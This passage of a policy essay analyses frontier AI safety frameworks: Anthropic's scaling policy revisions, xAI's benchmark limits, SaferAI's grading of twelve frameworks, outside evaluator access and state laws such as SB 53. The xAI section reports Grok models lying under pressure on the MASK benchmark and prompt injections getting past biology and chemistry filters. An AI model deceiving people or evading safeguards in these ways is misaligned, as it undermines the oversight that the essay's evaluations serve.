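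Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, argues that if one developer stopped to add protections while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

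In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. The research organisation GovAI is more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It would rather Anthropic be honest about what it can promise than have a commitment it would not keep, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

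The old promise was weaker than this argument suggests. It included a provision, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another company developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk. The new policy has a similar requirement, and the board must approve any decision that depends heavily on what competitors are doing. The main loss is that stopping is no longer the default. Anthropic used to have to stop unless it invoked an exception, and now it may continue if it explains why.

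In return, some of the assumptions behind the tests are now explicit. Anthropic wrote that it could not specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold, so it replaced its fixed safety levels with written arguments. It publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the case about misaligned models into numbered claims, including one that its list of threats is good enough. Anthropic also admits there that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Barnett and Thiergart wanted developers to state assumptions like these.

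Anthropic also publishes goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments. One was to develop, by January 2027, a way of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for breaking its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported success in October, after the company compared an automated system with earlier bounties on its biological weapons filters. If the comparison was fair, this is a large increase in adversarial effort that no law required, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

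One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for AI research is for AI to double the pace at which AI improves. Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall progress. The day before, it had written that its newest model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain (Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A fixed test of one model could not have given such an early warning. But Anthropic's duty to get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report applies to models that cross the threshold, so it is unclear whether a judgement about the general trend triggers that duty.

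On 30 November, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive had announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, so a company can do more than its framework requires. But the pause covers less than the old promise, which applied to training as well as release, and nobody outside Anthropic could have counted on the pause happening.

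### xAI's benchmark limits

xAI came closest to writing a compliance test for itself. xAI (2025) published a draft framework in February 2025 with examples of limits on dangerous knowledge. One was a score of 15% on a virology test where expert virologists average about 22%. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, scored roughly 60% on the text questions. The draft limit may have been meant for a model with its safeguards switched on, but a company that had committed to 15% would still have had a serious problem.

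xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025) reported at the time, and published one about six weeks later. On the same day, xAI (2025) issued its first final framework, which had no capability limits. It had two limits on behaviour instead, and xAI (2025) kept both in the December version. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a public benchmark called MASK.

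MASK puts a model under pressure to say something false, asks it separately what it believes, and compares the answers. xAI's safety framework required a model to lie less than half the time on this test. That limit was clear, easy to check and repeatable by outsiders, but it was also very lenient, and half is a strange threshold. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI. This may be too dismissive, since a model that lies under pressure is harder to supervise.

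Grok 4 had a dishonesty rate of 43% on MASK. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports rates of 49% and 46% for the two versions of Grok 4's successor, so the model got worse and still passed. Because MASK has 1,000 questions, a score of 49% has a margin of error of about 3 points. A model with a true rate of 51% would have had about a one-in-four chance of passing.

xAI's other limit was stricter, but it did not specify whether the person asking was trying to get around the safeguards. The filter meant to catch restricted biology questions missed 3% of them when users asked directly and 20% when they added a prompt injection. For chemistry, the figures were 0% and 12%. Whether the limit covered such attempts could therefore decide whether the model passed, although the model might have refused some of the questions that got past the filter.

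The next model did much better on honesty. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK. But over the same period, the share of harmful multi-step tasks the model carried out rose from 14% to 30%, and the success rate of prompt injections on a standard test from 5% to 33%. xAI may have changed how it ran these tests, so the comparison is rough. Neither measure had a limit, though either may matter more than the dishonesty rate to someone who gives the model access to their email.

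xAI (2026) removed both limits from the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, and no longer mentions MASK. It promises to release a model only if the risks are acceptable, but doesn't publish a number that would make them unacceptable. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, the dishonesty rate is 0.67% on a version of the benchmark that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. That correction seems right, because an actor playing a thief isn't confessing to a crime. It also means that nobody can compare the score with the earlier ones. xAI now calls the result an indicator rather than a pass or fail.

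xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that the model is below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, although the public framework contains none. xAI may have given regulators a fuller version. The same card has tests that the December framework did not name, including one in which the model attacks realistic copies of websites with known flaws. The December framework had named Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that Anthropic's model nearly completed in February. xAI had always reserved the right to change its benchmarks, so it could have adopted harder ones without giving up its published limits.

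### Twelve frameworks, graded

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: how companies identify risks, analyse them, reduce them and organise decisions. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored the fourth, and two more then checked the scores for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

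Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could have promised far more by adopting commitments their peers had already made.

Coverage was one of the weakest points. Most companies monitored two to four kinds of danger, and none scored above 10% on having a process for finding new ones. Only OpenAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, described any outside verification of their safeguards against misuse, and both left it optional. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

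The scores have limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They graded what companies had written, so a careful company with a short document would do badly, and they did not judge whether a promised process was any good. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The finding that no company set a measurable threshold for its safeguards seems too strong, because xAI's limit of 1 in 20 on restricted questions looks like one.

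The grading also rewards what makes a good compliance standard. One company lost marks for writing "may consider" instead of "will", because outsiders cannot hold it to "may consider". But a company that isn't sure which test will work next year has a good reason to write "may". OpenAI got 90% for how well it described elicitation, which is close to a research skill, while nearly every company did badly on numerical limits. Companies seem to have kept the tests flexible largely by leaving enforceable parts out of their frameworks.

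### What outside evaluators got

Companies have given outside testers very different amounts of access. For Grok 4.20, xAI gave them an early snapshot to test for refusals and deception, while most of its own published results came from the final version. By Grok 4.6, it was giving them an unrestricted version, and xAI reports that they confirmed its own findings on hacking. Testing an unrestricted version is much better because safeguards can hide what a model can do.

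When METR tested GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about how the model had been trained. In exchange, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could take it into account, but they could not know what the report would have contained without it.

Anthropic's 2026 policy is stricter on this point than any framework in the SaferAI study. Under the July version, outside reviewers may have no financial interest in the company, must see the risk report with almost nothing removed, and can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors, must approve the reviewer and can request a review. But a review is compulsory only if a highly capable model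 is involved and the public report omits important information, and Anthropic largely decides whether those conditions are met. The revision that loosened Anthropic's promise to pause also led to better outside checks, at least on paper.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluation also depends on employees who can talk to the evaluators. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke the company's rules on handling sensitive information.

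The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

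Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the rules. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling who sends out its secrets, and an evaluator needs candid answers from people who know where a model is weak. When access is voluntary, the company decides which answers disclose too much, and an employee may find out only by being fired. Even if OpenAI is right about these three, other researchers will probably be more careful about what they tell METR.

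California's law protects employees who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a serious danger. Outside evaluators are not on that list. A law could add them, or require each company to write down, before an evaluation begins, what its staff may tell the evaluator.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest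 company covered, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of global turnover.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue limit. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), companies must publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

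These laws mostly leave the tests to the company. California's SB 53, as quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects. A company with a weak approach can comply by describing it accurately. The law's list of dangers is also narrower than the EU's. According to xAI's December framework, SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, unsupervised crimes by an AI, or a model that escapes control. Manipulation is not a separate category.

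Stelling and colleagues also point out that it is unclear what counts as a company breaking its own framework. If SB 53 had applied in 2024, Anthropic's three-day delay might have been a violation, while a company that had promised to test "periodically" would have been in compliance.

Audits could make this worse or better, depending on what they check. Anthropic already pays for a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, not whether the results were sound. A legally required audit of that kind could confirm that a report came out on time but miss that the testers had used last year's tools. An auditor able to repeat some of the tests would learn more, but would cost more and be harder to find.

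### Do companies promise less?

OpenAI added its clause about rivals, Anthropic excluded more insiders and xAI dropped its draft capability limits before California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The timing suggests that legal penalties can't be the whole explanation for weaker promises. Competition and the cost of safeguards were enough to loosen them without any fine. Punishing companies for breaking voluntary promises still gives them a reason to make fewer.

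xAI kept its numbers in the version of its framework it wrote to comply with SB 53, even though it could then be penalized under that law for missing them. It removed them six months later, about a month before the AI Office gained its powers. xAI may have feared enforcement, or agreed with critics that MASK was a poor measure, but it has not published a reason that would settle this.

The clearest sign of legal caution is that companies now write two documents. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues graded the company's older policy instead because they found it more comprehensive. Anthropic has since written that it will address legal requirements in separate documents when they exceed or differ from its policy. OpenAI likewise has a *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its Preparedness Framework. The headings in the *Frontier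 Governance Framework* combine the EU's term "systemic risk" with California's "critical safety incident".

Having two documents may be a sensible way for a company to stay adaptable. The company can be ambitious in one and cautious in the other, and it can change the ambitious one quickly. But if only the cautious one legally counts as its framework, the state can enforce very little of what the company tells the public about safety.

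METR revised its August 2025 template for a safety framework in November to cover California's SB 53, and compared the two drafts. The November draft added reports on the risks of models a company uses internally, and a log of changes to the framework. So a document can satisfy both the Code and SB 53 without becoming vaguer. But METR wrote the template for an imaginary company that can't be fined, so the comparison doesn't show what real companies did.

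The law has probably led OpenAI and xAI to include risks in their frameworks that they had previously chosen to leave out. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, but its governance framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four dangers in the Code. xAI's June framework names all four.

A commitment to cover more risks doesn't always lead to better tests. In November 2025, xAI measured "persuasion" with a game in which Grok tries to trick a weaker model into saying a codeword. In April 2026, xAI reported the same game under the Code's heading, "harmful manipulation", and called it a particularly simple benchmark. The model cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 have no section on manipulation.

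A better study would list every checkable promise in each framework before and after the laws, then compare companies above the $500 million limit with those below it. If the large companies cut more promises, the laws would be the likely cause. Legislators could reduce the incentive to cut promises without waiting for that study. They could set a minimum that every company must meet and fine companies that fall below it. A company that missed one of its own stricter targets would only have to disclose and explain the miss, as Anthropic did in 2024 when its evaluations were three days late.
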